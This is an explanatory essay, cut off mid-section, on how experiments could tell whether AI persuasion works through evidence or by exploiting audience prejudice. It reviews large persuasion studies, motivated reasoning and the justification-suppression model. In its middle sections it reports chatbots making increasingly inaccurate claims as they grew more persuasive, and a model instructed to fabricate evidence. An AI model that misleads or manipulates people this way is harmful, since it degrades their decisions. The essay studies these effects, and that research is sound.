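# Testing whether persuasive AI outputs work by exploiting audience prejudice

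## What a test has to tell apart

AI persuasion is a change in people's beliefs, preferences or behaviour caused by the output of an AI system, usually a chatbot built on a large language model (a program that generates text from patterns in a very large body of writing). Researchers commonly measure it by asking people to rate their opinion on a numerical scale and recording how far a message or conversation shifts the rating. The size of the shift does not show what caused it. A chatbot may produce the same shift by giving people evidence they lacked or by linking its conclusion to a group they already dislike, such as migrants, a religious minority or the supporters of a rival political party.

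Suppose a chatbot argues that a town should close a hostel, citing its annual cost to the town and its safety record. Some townspeople read a version in which the residents are migrant workers, and others read one with identical figures in which the residents are students. Support for closure rises 14 points on a 100-point scale among people who read about migrant workers and 6 points among those who read about students. The town and the numbers are fictitious, but *What Triggers Public Opposition to Immigration?* (Brader, Valentino and Suhay, 2008) found a similar pattern in real opinion. News about the costs of immigration raised white Americans' opposition far more when the story featured Latino immigrants than when it featured Europeans.

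The two averages don't show that evidence accounts for 6 points and prejudice for the other 8. Some readers may infer from the word "migrant" that the workers will stay for years, whereas students leave in June, so the same annual cost would add up to a larger bill. Even if they are wrong, their inference is a mistaken belief rather than a dislike of migrants. Other readers may feel a hostility that the figures neither caused nor justify. The 6 points don't cleanly measure the effect of the evidence either, because many townspeople dislike students.

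Brader and colleagues faced the same ambiguity. The ethnicity of the immigrants in a news story might change readers' opinions by changing how severe they believe the problem is, or by triggering an emotion that acts independently of those beliefs. A change in opinion alone would fit either explanation, so they examined beliefs and emotions separately. They concluded that anxiety accounted for much of the effect. They added that fear of another group is not necessarily irrational, though it can lead people to react more strongly than the facts warrant and to treat equivalent situations unequally.

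### What the experiments can isolate

Random assignment means that chance decides who reads which version. If townspeople chose for themselves, those who picked the story about migrants might already have been angrier. With random assignment, the two groups start out alike on average in age, politics, temper and even traits that nobody measured. Any later difference in their opinions comes from the version they read or from chance, and chance has less effect in larger samples.

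*Decoding prejudice toward Hispanics* (Hartman, Newman and Bell, 2014) applied this method in a telephone survey of 275 white, non-Hispanic Americans. Respondents heard about an immigrant who had, for instance, overstayed a visa, and the survey randomly varied the immigrant's ethnic origin. Respondents found the same conduct more offensive when the immigrant was Hispanic. Research on race has used this design for longer. In one earlier experiment, interviewers asked people how angry they felt at either "a man" or "a black man" who collected welfare out of laziness.

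A control group, which receives either no persuasive message or a neutral one, supplies the baseline. Without it, the hostel's 14 points might include a shift that would have happened anyway, for example because the local paper reported a fire that week. The choice of baseline also determines what a difference measures. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) reports an experiment in which some people read a short message indicating that the model was biased against their own party, while the control group read something neutral. The warning cut persuasion by 28%, so a conversation that would otherwise have moved opinion 10 points would have moved it about 7. Because the baseline was people who read a neutral message, the 28% measures the effect of the warning rather than the effect of the conversation.

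A moderator is a reader's trait, measured beforehand, on which the size of a message's effect may depend. Dislike of migrants could be one. In *The persuasive power of large language models* (2026), which concerns whether people resist a model from another country, the trait was collective narcissism, roughly how fiercely a person guards their nation's standing. An interaction is the amount by which one factor's effect changes when another factor changes. The paper's hypothesis was an interaction between nationality and topic, with a foreign model meeting more resistance on political questions than on harmless ones. In the experiment, the model's apparent nationality made no detectable difference to how far it moved people's opinions.

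Interactions matter here because averages hide them. Imagine two towns in which half the readers dislike migrants and half do not:

| Readers | Points moved, migrant version | Points moved, student version | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Town A, dislike migrants | 22 | 6 | 16 |
| Town A, do not | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Town B, dislike migrants | 14 | 6 | 8 |
| Town B, do not | 14 | 6 | 8 |

Both towns produce averages of 14 and 6. In Town A, naming migrants adds 16 points among people who dislike them and nothing among everyone else, an interaction of 16. In Town B the interaction is zero, so naming migrants has the same effect on both groups. An experimenter who publishes only the averages cannot tell which town the readers came from. Even the full table for Town A doesn't show that prejudice causes the difference, because experimenters cannot randomly assign prejudice. People who dislike migrants may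 also differ from their neighbours in what they believe about hostels, costs and crime, and those beliefs could explain the result.

### Persuasion, manipulation and prejudice

The definitions used for AI systems come largely from work on influence between people. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut et al., 2024) defines persuasion as influencing a belief or an action in a way the person could at least in theory resist. Coercion differs because it works by threats or by incentives too strong to refuse.

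Persuasion can be rational or manipulative. Rational persuasion influences people through relevant facts and reasons that they can examine and reject, while manipulation gets around or weakens their reasoning. El-Sayed and colleagues count an AI output as manipulative if it is likely to convince people by exploiting cognitive biases and mental shortcuts, or by misrepresenting information, in ways likely to degrade their decision-making. Under this definition, a tester doesn't have to decide whether a chatbot intends anything. But they concede that rational persuasion and manipulation are hard to separate in practice, and give the example of a fitness coach who cites the proven health benefits of exercise and shames the client's body in the same session. Philosophers still disagree about whether influence is manipulative because it bypasses reason, tricks people, or pressures them.

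In 1954 the psychologist Gordon Allport gave the classic definition of prejudice as "an antipathy based upon a faulty and inflexible generalization". Hartman and colleagues note that most later scholars dropped the requirement that the generalization be faulty. This makes testing easier, because an experimenter has to show only that the dislike existed, not that it was mistaken. Under this broader definition, prejudice (or group animus) is a negative attitude toward people because of the group they belong to, which the audience already held before receiving the message.

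Sibley and Barlow (2016), in *An Introduction to the Psychology of Prejudice*, object that any definition of prejudice built on antipathy is incomplete. It leaves out patronising attitudes, such as the idea that women are weak and need protection, and favouritism towards one's own group, both of which can sustain inequality without hostility. The objection is fair as a point about inequality. In the hostel case, though, a townsperson who bears migrants no ill will but wants the building for local families might also move 14 points, and under the narrower definition, that movement does not come from prejudice.

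Hostility between political parties falls under the definition. If the chatbot mentions that the hostel's owner gives money to the Republican Party, Democrats who dislike Republicans may find the cost figures more damning. Mentioning a donation to the Democratic Party could have the same effect on Republicans who dislike Democrats.

Finally, a message exploits prejudice when it shifts people's opinions further than its evidence warrants because they already dislike the group it concerns. Both parts of this definition are needed, since readers can overreact to the hostel's safety record just because they are bad at percentages, and a reader who detests migrants can still shift their opinion exactly as far as the record justifies.

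### Why evidence and prejudice are hard to separate

Research on motivated reasoning, which is reasoning steered by the conclusion a person wants to reach, suggests that people respond to reasons and to their dislikes together. In *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, Kunda (1990) reviewed several decades of experiments and concluded that people are more likely to reach conclusions they want to reach, but only if they can build a seemingly reasonable case for them. Removing the reasons from a message may therefore not show how much of its effect came from the audience's dislikes.

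On Kunda's account, someone who wants to reach a conclusion searches memory for beliefs and rules that would support it, and sometimes combines them into new beliefs. The person accepts the conclusion if the result seems like it would persuade a dispassionate observer, and gives it up if the search turns up too little. People do not notice that the search was selective, or that they would have recalled different facts if they had wanted a different conclusion, so they keep what she, borrowing a phrase from other psychologists, calls an "illusion of objectivity".

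Several of the experiments Kunda describes show that people lean towards the conclusions they want, but only as far as the evidence lets them. Klein and Kunda told participants that a man would be either their partner or their opponent in a history quiz, then showed them a sample of his play in which he answered everything correctly. People who expected him as a partner rated his knowledge higher, but those who expected to face him still rated him above average, because a perfect score was hard to explain away. Some of them tried to do so by rating the average student as better at the task, and giving luck a larger role, than the prospective partners did. In a study by Omoto and Borgida, white men who expected to date a white woman rated her no more favourably than men who expected only a brief meeting, although other experiments had found that the prospect of a date makes people more generous.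 The men had learned little about her beyond her tastes in things like food and colour, and Kunda suggests that this gave them nothing with which to justify a more flattering view.

The quiz experiment is strong evidence because it randomly assigned what people would want to believe. Many studies of motivated reasoning instead compare people who already differ, and Kunda acknowledges the weakness of this. In one of her own studies, women who consumed a lot of caffeine were less convinced by an article about its dangers to women than women who consumed little. They may not have wanted to believe the article, or they may already have thought caffeine was safer. To check, she also tested men, who presumably held the same beliefs about caffeine but had nothing to fear from the article. Among the men, heavy and light consumers did not differ. She concluded that motivation clearly affects reasoning,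 but that the case for the selective search through memory was "by no means ironclad" because most of the evidence for it was indirect.

This applies to a townsperson who dislikes migrants and would be glad to see the hostel go. "I don't like them" would not persuade a dispassionate observer and may not satisfy the townsperson, but the hostel's cost and safety record would do both. Suppose that a message with no figures moves opinion 2 points against a migrant hostel and not at all against a student hostel. Adding the figures then moves opinion a further 12 points in the migrant version (from 2 to 14) and 6 in the student version (from 0 to 6). The additional 6 points appear only when the figures and the word "migrant" occur together. If dislike causes the difference, those points result from the evidence and the prejudice jointly and can't be divided between them.

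This has awkward consequences for the more obvious tests. Checking the chatbot's facts will not settle the matter, because accurate and relevant figures are the best material a motivated reader could have. Asking readers why they changed their minds will not settle it either: they will mention the cost, and they will mean it. (How an argument can also make a prejudice easier to voice is a further matter, on which social psychologists have theories of their own.)

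Telling people to be fair does little to reduce their bias. In research on capital punishment that Kunda reviews, people judged studies that contradicted their views more harshly than studies that supported them, and telling them to be objective made no difference. The bias disappeared when the researchers asked them what they would have thought of the same study if its results had come out the other way. The equivalent question for the hostel is what readers would make of the same figures if the residents were students.

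### Appeal, effect and wrongness

People who say a message exploits prejudice often treat three questions as one: whether the text appeals to prejudice, whether it works because of prejudice, and whether it is wrong to use.

Whether a text appeals to prejudice is a question about its content, so a reader can try to answer it without knowing whether the text persuaded anyone. Noggle (2021), in *Manipulation in Politics*, lists a leader's appeal to xenophobia in support of restrictive immigration policies among the things people commonly call manipulation. He also discusses two American campaign advertisements. The Willie Horton advertisement, used against the Democrat Michael Dukakis in 1988, featured a Black man convicted of murder who committed further violent crimes while on furlough from prison. The Daisy advertisement, used against the Republican Barry Goldwater in 1964, showed a small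 child counting flowers before a nuclear explosion. Critics cite both as manipulative, and both appeal to fear, but only the first put a member of a racial minority at the centre of its threat, which shows that an appeal to fear need not be an appeal to prejudice.

Only evidence about readers can show whether a text works because of their prejudice. A crude tirade against migrants may persuade nobody. The hostel message contains no hostile words, so inspecting it for bigotry would turn up nothing, yet its choice of noun adds 8 points to its effect. Checking a text for accuracy isn't enough either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) points out that selecting which true information to present may itself be manipulative. For example, a chatbot could accurately report every safety incident at the hostel but leave out the worse record of the hotel next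 door.

Measurement alone cannot settle whether using the message is wrong, because that is a moral question. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats identifying manipulation and evaluating it as separate tasks. El-Sayed and colleagues report a common view that manipulation is wrong in itself, though other considerations can sometimes outweigh that wrong. If the hostel is a fire trap, someone should tell the town, even though some residents will welcome the news for bad reasons. Publishing the tirade may have been wrong even though it persuaded nobody.

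## The view that AI persuades by supplying information

One account of AI persuasion holds that chatbots change minds mainly by telling people things they did not know. Science Media Centre Spain's *Conversations with AI chatbots can significantly influence the direction of the vote* concluded from two large studies published in 2025 that chatbots persuade less through psychological manipulation than by accumulating factual claims. If that is right in general, most of the shift in opinion against the hostel would come from its cost and safety record, and a reader's dislike of migrants would matter little.

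Many researchers had expected facts to persuade poorly, because theories of politically motivated reasoning cast doubt on whether evidence could move partisans at all. Those theories encouraged scholars to look for appeals tailored to an audience's identity and temperament. Some experiments, however, suggested that new information moves people in the same direction whatever they believed beforehand. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues compared factual arguments with tailored appeals on a much larger scale than anyone had before.

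### Eight strategies on 707 issues

Between December 2024 and May 2025, the researchers collected 76,977 responses from 42,357 adults in the UK, some of whom took part more than once. Each participant read a political statement, rated their agreement with it from 0 to 100 on three questions, and wrote their reasons. They then exchanged messages with one of 19 language models instructed to persuade them, and answered the same three questions again. The average conversation lasted about nine minutes. A control group had no persuasive conversation. The 707 statements covered most of British politics and included both left-leaning and right-leaning positions. For example, one called for lifting the two-child limit on benefits, and another called for reducing immigration so that public services could meet demand.

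Chance decided which of eight strategies the model had to follow:

| Strategy | What the instructions asked of the model |
|---|---|
| Information | Lead with facts, studies and expert opinion that the person is unlikely to know |
| Deep canvassing | Draw out the person's views and listen before offering arguments |
| Storytelling | Build the case around people's experiences |
| Norms | Show that others in the person's community agree |
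| Moral reframing | Connect the position to the person's own moral values |
| Debate | Combine many kinds of appeal and rebut every objection |
| Mega | Mix the strategies above freely |
| Basic | Be as persuasive as possible |

The information strategy moved opinion the most, by 10.6 points relative to the control group. That was 27% more than the basic instruction, which simply told the model to be persuasive and moved opinion 8.3 points. The next best strategy beat the basic instruction by only 1.4 points. Deep canvassing and moral reframing, which some researchers who study human persuaders favor, did worse than the basic instruction.

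If chatbots persuaded by finding each listener's weak spots, information about the listener should make them much more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues found that it helped very little. They tried putting the person's initial rating and reasons into the model's instructions, training models on conversations that included such details, and building a reward model, which was given the person's age, education, party and other traits and scored possible replies by how persuasive they were likely to be. Personalisation added an average of 0.43 points to an effect of 8.5, and none of the three methods added more than one point. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, also found that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one.

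To explain why the information strategy did so well, Hackenburg and colleagues measured claim density, the number of checkable factual claims an AI makes in a conversation. They had OpenAI's GPT-4o list every checkable claim in the persuaders' messages, except those that were obvious or widely known, and it found 466,769. Two professional fact-checkers then counted the claims in 198 of the messages by hand. Their counts correlated with GPT-4o's at 0.87, where 1 would be a perfect correlation.

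Strategies that produced more claims also persuaded more. The correlation was 0.77, but with only eight strategies, the true figure could plausibly lie anywhere from 0.09 to 0.99. Each additional claim was associated with a further 0.3 points of opinion change. The most persuasive model in the study, a version of GPT-4o from March 2025, made more than 25 claims per conversation when it followed the information strategy and fewer than 10 with the others.

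They also estimated how far claim density could explain the variation in persuasiveness across all combinations of model, training method, strategy and personalisation. One statistical model predicted how many claims each combination would produce, and a second used those predictions to predict people's final opinions. Claim density explained 44% of the variation in effects between combinations, and 75% among models that had received their developers' own conversational training.

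These percentages describe differences between experimental conditions, such as one model with one strategy against another model with another. The influence of prejudice would appear in differences between people who had the same kind of conversation but changed their views by different amounts, and the percentages don't cover those differences. A study could find that claim density explains 75% of the variation between conditions even if prejudice explained most of the variation between people within a condition.

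Some of the gains also look too large for claims alone to have produced. When the reward model chose the replies of the smaller group of models that the team had trained itself, persuasion rose by 2.3 points and the number of claims by 1.15. Hackenburg and colleagues treat this joint rise as support for their account. But at 0.3 points per claim, 1.15 extra claims would add only about a third of a point. Unless the rate is higher for these models than it was across the eight strategies, something else in the replies that the reward model preferred accounted for most of the improvement.

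Accuracy fell as the number of claims rose. A version of GPT-4o with web search rated 81% of all claims as more accurate than not. For claims made by the March 2025 GPT-4o, that share was 62% under the information strategy and 78% under the others. GPT-4.5 showed similar drops in two studies. Hackenburg and colleagues also selected the 500 conversations that their statistical model predicted would be most persuasive. Those conversations moved opinion by 15.9 points, and by 26.1 points among people who initially disagreed. They contained 22.5 claims on average, 30% of them inaccurate, compared with 5.6 claims and 16% across all conversations.

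The falsehoods do not seem to have caused the persuasion. In one condition, a model was instructed to make up evidence whenever that would work better than the truth. It became slightly less accurate and no more persuasive. David Rand, who worked on both 2025 studies, told Science News that "it's not like lies are more compelling than truth" (*Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*).

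### Taking the facts away

A comparison of strategies shows that adding information helps. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of removing it. Voters in three countries each talked with a model that favoured one of two leading candidates: Kamala Harris or Donald Trump in the United States, Mark Carney or Pierre Poilievre in Canada, and the centrist Rafał Trzaskowski or the right-wing Karol Nawrocki in Poland. The standard instructions told the models to be positive, respectful and fact-based. In Canada and Poland, the researchers told some models to keep the conversation general and avoid specific facts about the candidate's qualifications or policies.

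The table shows how far voters moved towards the model's candidate, on a 100-point scale:

| Candidate the model supported | With facts | Without facts |
|---|---|---|
| Carney (Canada) | 4.6 | 2.0 |
| Poilievre (Canada) | 5.2 | 2.5 |
| Trzaskowski (Poland) | 5.2 | 1.9 |
| Nawrocki (Poland) | 5.2 | 0.4 |

Gabriela Czarnek told Polskie Radio that the persuasive effect in Poland dropped by 78% when the researchers stopped the model from referring to facts. The same calculation for Canada gives a drop of just over half. Without facts, the pro-Nawrocki model had no measurable effect on voters as a whole, and it moved Nawrocki's supporters 3.3 points towards his opponent. Facts helped candidates on both the left and the right, as the information account would predict.

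However, the no-facts version also left out the standard instructions to use compelling arguments, address the voter's concerns and answer counter-arguments. Lin and colleagues had two language models classify the tactics in each conversation, and found that the no-facts models also made fewer pre-emptive rebuttals and did less to make voters think the question through. The 78% therefore measures the combined loss of facts, rebuttals and reasoned discussion. It still supports the view that reasons matter more than charm, but it does not isolate the contribution of facts. Participants also knew that the AI would try to persuade them, so its effects in a real campaign may differ (Nature Asia, 2025).

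### Slowing the AI down

The best evidence for the information account comes from *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which analysed 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people across four experiments. It compared AI with human persuaders, including ordinary members of the public, the winners of an online persuasion tournament, 56 elite debaters (four of them world champions) and professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm. In the three experiments on political opinions, the AI models all followed the information strategy. The AI beat the canvassers by 5.9 points and the debaters by 4.6, even though the debaters chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win prizes of up to £1,000.

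The researchers then tried to close the gap in two ways. First, they gave 43 of the debaters a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI, review their old conversations and see what it would have written in their place. The AI still led the coached debaters by 4.1 points. Second, the researchers held some of the AI models to roughly the debaters' message length and speed. In the first experiment, a debater's message had averaged 54 words and taken about a minute and a half to arrive, while the AI had produced 294 words almost instantly. The estimated difference in persuasiveness between the restricted AI and the coached debaters was 0.0 points, with a margin of error of about 1.7 either way.

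Throttling cut the AI's claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Ratings of argument strength and of how much people had learned each fell by about 12 points, while ratings of enjoyment and of feeling understood fell by about half as much. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims predicted 89% of the variation in persuasive effect.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues used a regression to test whether the AI had any advantage beyond its extra claims. They predicted each person's final opinion from both the number of claims the person had received and whether the persuader was human or AI. They used the logarithm of the number of claims, so going from 5 claims to 10 counts the same as going from 10 to 20. After they accounted for claims, whether the persuader was human or AI made little difference. Humans did 0.9 points worse than AI if the throttled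 models were left out and 1.4 points better if they were included, and neither figure was distinguishable from zero. The researchers conclude that claim density may account for much of the AI's advantage.

One comparison fits this conclusion badly. Coaching raised the debaters' output by about 1.6 claims per conversation, or 54%, which implies that they went from roughly 3 claims to between 4 and 5. The throttled AI made about 12, more than twice as many, but was no more persuasive than the coached debaters. Either each of the debaters' claims was more persuasive, or they were also persuading people in some other way.

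The fourth experiment measured behaviour instead of opinion. After talking with either an AI or a canvasser, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity. The AI was instructed to share concrete facts about what individual donations achieve. It increased the average gift by 21p compared with a control group, and the canvassers increased it by 7p.

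This is impressive evidence that AI can persuade, but weaker evidence that it does so by supplying information. The AI used only one strategy, so the experiment offers no comparison with an AI that relied on, say, guilt. Participants rated the AI above the canvassers on all seven mechanisms the researchers asked about, including supplying information, stirring emotions and making people anticipate regret. The researchers warn that these ratings may partly reflect a general sense of having been convinced. They also cite earlier work in which information-dense conversations were less effective at prompting political action than at changing attitudes.

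### What the strategies left out

None of the eight strategies in the 2025 study included an instruction to appeal to hostility towards a group. The debate strategy came closest, because its list of possible appeals included populism, national greatness and crisis, any of which a speaker could turn against foreigners or a despised elite. But the list also included fairness, common sense and cost-benefit analysis, and the model could choose among them all. The norms strategy appealed to the listener's own community, which is closer to the favouritism that Sibley and Barlow describe than to dislike of outsiders.

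The basic and mega strategies allowed the model to try hostility if that seemed likely to work. It is unclear whether any model did so, because Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues report the number and accuracy of the models' claims but not how often the models disparaged anyone. If a model avoided insulting groups under ordinary instructions, we could learn little from it about how well such insults work.

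The personalisation results have a similar gap, because the models had no measure of how a person felt about migrants, Muslims or supporters of the other party. They could receive the person's age, gender, education, ideology, party and trust in AI, and anything the person wrote about the issue. A model might infer feelings about these groups from someone's party or written reasons, so the small effect of personalisation is some evidence that tailoring of this kind adds little. The results don't show what would happen if a model were told whom a person disliked and instructed to use that information.

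Averaging over hundreds of issues could also hide an effect that appears on only a few. The topics in the later experiments ranged from asylum and border control to road maintenance and water infrastructure. Suppose that hostile language added 8 points to the effect of a message about immigration, as the word "migrant" did in the hostel example, and nothing to the effect of other messages. If one conversation in fifteen were about immigration, the overall average would rise by about half a point, roughly the size of the personalisation effect, which the researchers describe as small.

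Lin and colleagues instructed their models to be positive and respectful, so their experiments were an even less likely place to find appeals to prejudice. Their list of tactics included stirring up anger and calling opponents names, but the definitions concerned attacks on a rival candidate or position, and a voter can be angry with a candidate without disliking any group. In the American experiment, participants also rated their feelings towards Democrats and Republicans before and after the conversation. Those who talked with the pro-Harris model and those who talked with the pro-Trump model ended up with almost identical average feelings towards each party, although their preferences between the candidates differed by about 3 points. The models therefore seem to have changed minds without creating new hostility between the parties. Hostility that voters already felt could still have made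 them more receptive, and comparing average feelings afterwards would not reveal this.

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues are cautious about generalizing their ranking of persuasion strategies. They suggest that storytelling and deep canvassing might work less well when an AI uses them, perhaps because people find an AI less empathetic, and they stress that these strategies were "just less effective as implemented by the LLMs in our context". Their experiments show that supplying information persuades better than telling stories, citing social norms or appealing to moral values, at least when a chatbot does it. They did not test exploiting prejudice, so their results leave open whether it would persuade more or less than supplying information.

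### What a count of claims measures

Even where claim density predicts persuasion, the experiments do not establish that the number of claims caused it. They randomly assigned the strategy a model followed, but none changed the number of claims while holding everything else constant. The information strategy also told the model to cite specific studies, correct misconceptions, use analogies and build a logical case instead of appealing to emotion, any of which could have helped. Throttling the AI came closer to a direct test, but it also shortened and slowed the messages, and people found the throttled AI more humanlike. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues partly address the effect of length by showing that persuasion was more strongly associated with the number of claims than with the number of words.

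Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues also define information as checkable claims "potentially relevant to their argument", but their counting procedure did not test whether a claim was relevant. Rational persuasion requires relevant facts. A chatbot arguing against the hostel could report the hostel's annual cost, or that police had once arrested a resident's cousin in another town, and either claim would add one to the count. A chatbot could also set out to exploit prejudice by listing true stories about crimes committed by migrants, and its claim density would be high. An appeal to prejudice can consist entirely of facts, so information and prejudice are not always rival explanations.

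High claim density does not show that people treated the claims as evidence either. According to the 2026 study, its data cannot distinguish between several explanations of why the number of claims matters. Each claim might add a little to the case. A longer list might be more likely to contain the one argument that a particular listener finds persuasive. Or people might take a large number of arguments as a sign that the position is strong. Only the first looks clearly like weighing evidence, and the third is the kind of mental shortcut that El-Sayed and colleagues had in mind when they defined manipulation.

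Some findings suggest that people were not examining the claims very closely. Close examination should have made inaccurate claims less persuasive, but Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues found that accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion, and that the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones. Listeners were hardly more likely to think a persuader had made things up when a larger share of the persuader's claims were false (a correlation of 0.05). Inaccurate claims were also linked as strongly as accurate ones to people's sense that they had learned a lot.

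The Polish election experiment fits this pattern. Under the standard instructions, the pro-Nawrocki model's statements scored about 6 points lower for accuracy than the pro-Trzaskowski model's did, but each model moved voters by 5.2 points. Scimex's *Can AI chatbots be used to influence voters?* reports that models arguing for right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims in all three countries.

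Listeners may still have been reasonable given these findings. Someone who hears a plausible statistic in conversation usually cannot check it, and may sensibly give it some weight even if it is false. But the findings do mean that the number of claims, or even of accurate claims, is a poor guide to how people reached their conclusions. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues also raise the possibility that the AI's long, rapid messages gave people less opportunity to think of objections than a human's shorter, slower ones did. If so, the volume of information would be persuasive partly because it interfered with reasoning.

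The researchers offer some evidence against this reading. Attitudes that people form without much thought tend to fade quickly, so if the AI had simply overwhelmed its listeners, its effects should have faded faster than those of human persuaders. In September 2026, five to ten months after their conversations, 2,782 participants from the three political experiments answered the original questions again. The AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which was indistinguishable from zero. The AI had kept at least as large a share of its effect as the humans had. But very little of either effect remained, and neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating.

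People also respond to who is making the claims. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, the warning of partisan bias made the chatbot less persuasive, even though it was instructed in every conversation to persuade the person of the consensus view among economists and not to fabricate evidence. This result is consistent with people weighing evidence, since a careful listener would discount claims from a biased source, but it is equally consistent with partisans rejecting good evidence because they associate it with the other side.

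Kunda's account of motivated reasoning also predicts that persuasion will rise with the number of claims, because more claims give people more material to justify the conclusion they want. This resembles the second explanation that Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues leave open, that a longer list is more likely to contain something that suits the listener. If a chatbot makes twelve claims about the hostel instead of three, a townsperson who dislikes migrants has four times as many chances to find one that sounds like a good reason to close it. Support for closure would then rise with the number of claims, as it would among neighbours who had no feelings about migrants and were learning more about the hostel.

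## The view that arguments give people permission to act on prejudice

On a rival account of persuasion, some people already dislike a group but hold back from showing it. An argument can move them without teaching them much, because it gives them a respectable reason to act on that dislike. For example, some townspeople may have wanted the migrant workers gone from the start but felt ashamed to sign a petition against them. When a chatbot tells them what the hostel costs, they sign, mainly because the cost gives them an excuse.

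People who hold this view can accept that chatbots persuade more when they make more factual claims. But they think the claims persuade by giving people a respectable excuse to act on prejudice, rather than by informing them, as the information account holds.

### How a reason releases a prejudice

The psychologists Christian Crandall and Amy Eshleman proposed the justification-suppression model in 2003. Its four parts are an underlying prejudice, the forces that suppress it, a justification that releases it, and its expression.

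The underlying prejudice does not have to be mistaken or undeserved. The model's definition includes dislike of murderers and drunk drivers, as White, Crandall and Davis (2022) explain in *Vicarious Justifications for Prejudice in the Application of Democratic Values*.

Social norms, empathy, a disapproving audience and a person's own values can all suppress a prejudice. One townsperson might say nothing about the migrants because the neighbours would disapprove, and another because they believe in treating everyone equally and are ashamed of how they feel. Some prejudices aren't suppressed, so people don't need an excuse to express them. For example, people say openly that they dislike drunk drivers.

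A justification is anything that lets a person express a suppressed prejudice without expecting guilt or punishment from others. It might be a stereotype, a belief that the group caused its own troubles, or a sense that the person's past good conduct has earned them some leeway. The person then expresses the prejudice in words or actions, or admits it to themselves.

Under this model, a message full of facts about migrants should have the most effect on people who dislike migrants and have been suppressing the dislike. People who don't dislike migrants, or who already say openly that they do, have no suppressed dislike to release. The message doesn't need hostile words, which might even weaken it by reminding readers of the dislike they were ashamed of. It also doesn't need to make anyone dislike migrants more, so a survey that measured feelings towards migrants before and after the message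 could find no change even though the message had led people to act on those feelings.

The effect should also depend on who is present. Democrats and Republicans can usually disparage the other party without disapproval when they are among their own. Facts about the hostel owner's political donations would release little prejudice in either setting, because people there have little reason to hold it back. They might release more in an office where supporters of both parties have to get along.

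The model can explain too much. White and colleagues write that anything can serve as a justification if it helps someone express a prejudice without expecting to be punished. If so, a critic could describe almost any persuasive message as a justification after it had worked. To test the model, researchers have to say beforehand whom a justification will affect and when. White and colleagues did so in a survey where anti-Black prejudice predicted how relevant people found principles such as due process, but only when the person in trouble had expressed that prejudice.

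### A market for reasons

Crandall and Eshleman's model describes what a justification does once someone has it. The philosopher Williams (2022), in *The marketplace of rationalizations*, asks where people get justifications. He starts from Kunda's point that people can believe what they want to only if they can find reasons for it. Williams calls this the rationalization constraint. People may want a belief because it comforts them, flatters their group or proves their loyalty.

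Kunda studied how individuals search their own minds for such reasons. Williams adds that when many people want to hold the same belief, they can leave this search to specialists. Politics creates a lot of demand for such justifications, because party members want to believe that their side deserves to win and that the other side is dangerous. The demand rises whenever opponents produce new evidence or arguments that threaten those beliefs.

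Williams gives three reasons to think that American partisans want more from friendly newspapers than a source they can sensibly trust because it shares their outlook. First, they will give up money to avoid hearing the other side's arguments. Second, Republican voters largely accepted their party's reversals on trade and foreign policy under Donald Trump, while right-wing media kept making the case against Democrats. This suggests that the voters wanted to defend a belief about the rival party rather than one about tariffs. Third, when partisans accept a fact-checker's verdict that a claim favouring their party was wrong, their support for the party doesn't fall.

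The suppliers of these arguments include newspapers, broadcasters, bloggers and people who post on social media. In return they get subscription fees, attention they can sell to advertisers, or admiration. They don't have to be cynical, and many probably think they are reporting the truth. Competition rewards those who argue well, much as clients seek out good defence lawyers.

Much of what they supply is accurate. Williams cites a study which found that newspapers with mostly Democratic readers gave more coverage to scandals involving Republicans, and newspapers with mostly Republican readers did the reverse. Another study found that a newspaper's slant followed the politics of its readers rather than its owners. Even if every story in such a paper were true, the selection could still justify what its readers already wanted to think.

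Good rationalizations are scarce because a convincing case takes skill to build and a reputation for reliability takes time to earn. Williams calls his article speculative and does not discuss AI in it, but his framework implies that if chatbots made convincing cases almost free to produce, people could get rationalizations for beliefs too rare to support a columnist. A newspaper could not support itself by justifying hostility to one hostel in one town, but a chatbot could write that case in seconds from the town's own accounts and then answer each doubt the reader raised.

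But language models would also make rebuttals easier to produce, and Williams has since become more hopeful about them. According to the Ukrainian outlet Hvylya, he argues in a later essay that they could reverse much of the damage done by social media by shifting what people read back towards evidence and expertise. The large persuasion experiments can't show which forecast is right, because the researchers told the models which side to argue, whereas people who want a rationalization would choose the side themselves.

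### Changing one word in a tweet

Williams is mostly concerned with how people convince themselves. A reason can also give people what Bursztyn, Egorov and colleagues (2023), in *Justifying Dissent*, call social cover. If the reason is publicly known, someone can voice a stigmatised view and be judged less harshly for it.

Social cover is hard to measure because an argument can lead people to speak out for several reasons. Suppose researchers gave an article to half of a group, and those who read it spoke out more than the others. The article might have changed their minds. They might have wanted to share it to persuade others. Or they might have already held the view and seen that the article made it safer to voice.

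To isolate the last of these, Bursztyn and colleagues recruited 1,122 Democrats and independents with Twitter accounts in October 2021 and had them all read the same *Washington Post* article. In it, a Princeton criminologist argued that more police officers on the street means less violent crime. The researchers then invited them to join a campaign against the movement to "defund the police", which sought to cut police budgets after a Minneapolis officer murdered George Floyd in 2020. Many Democrats agreed with the campaign but feared that saying so would make them look racist. In a separate survey, 80% of Democrats expected a serious backlash if they opposed defunding on social media.

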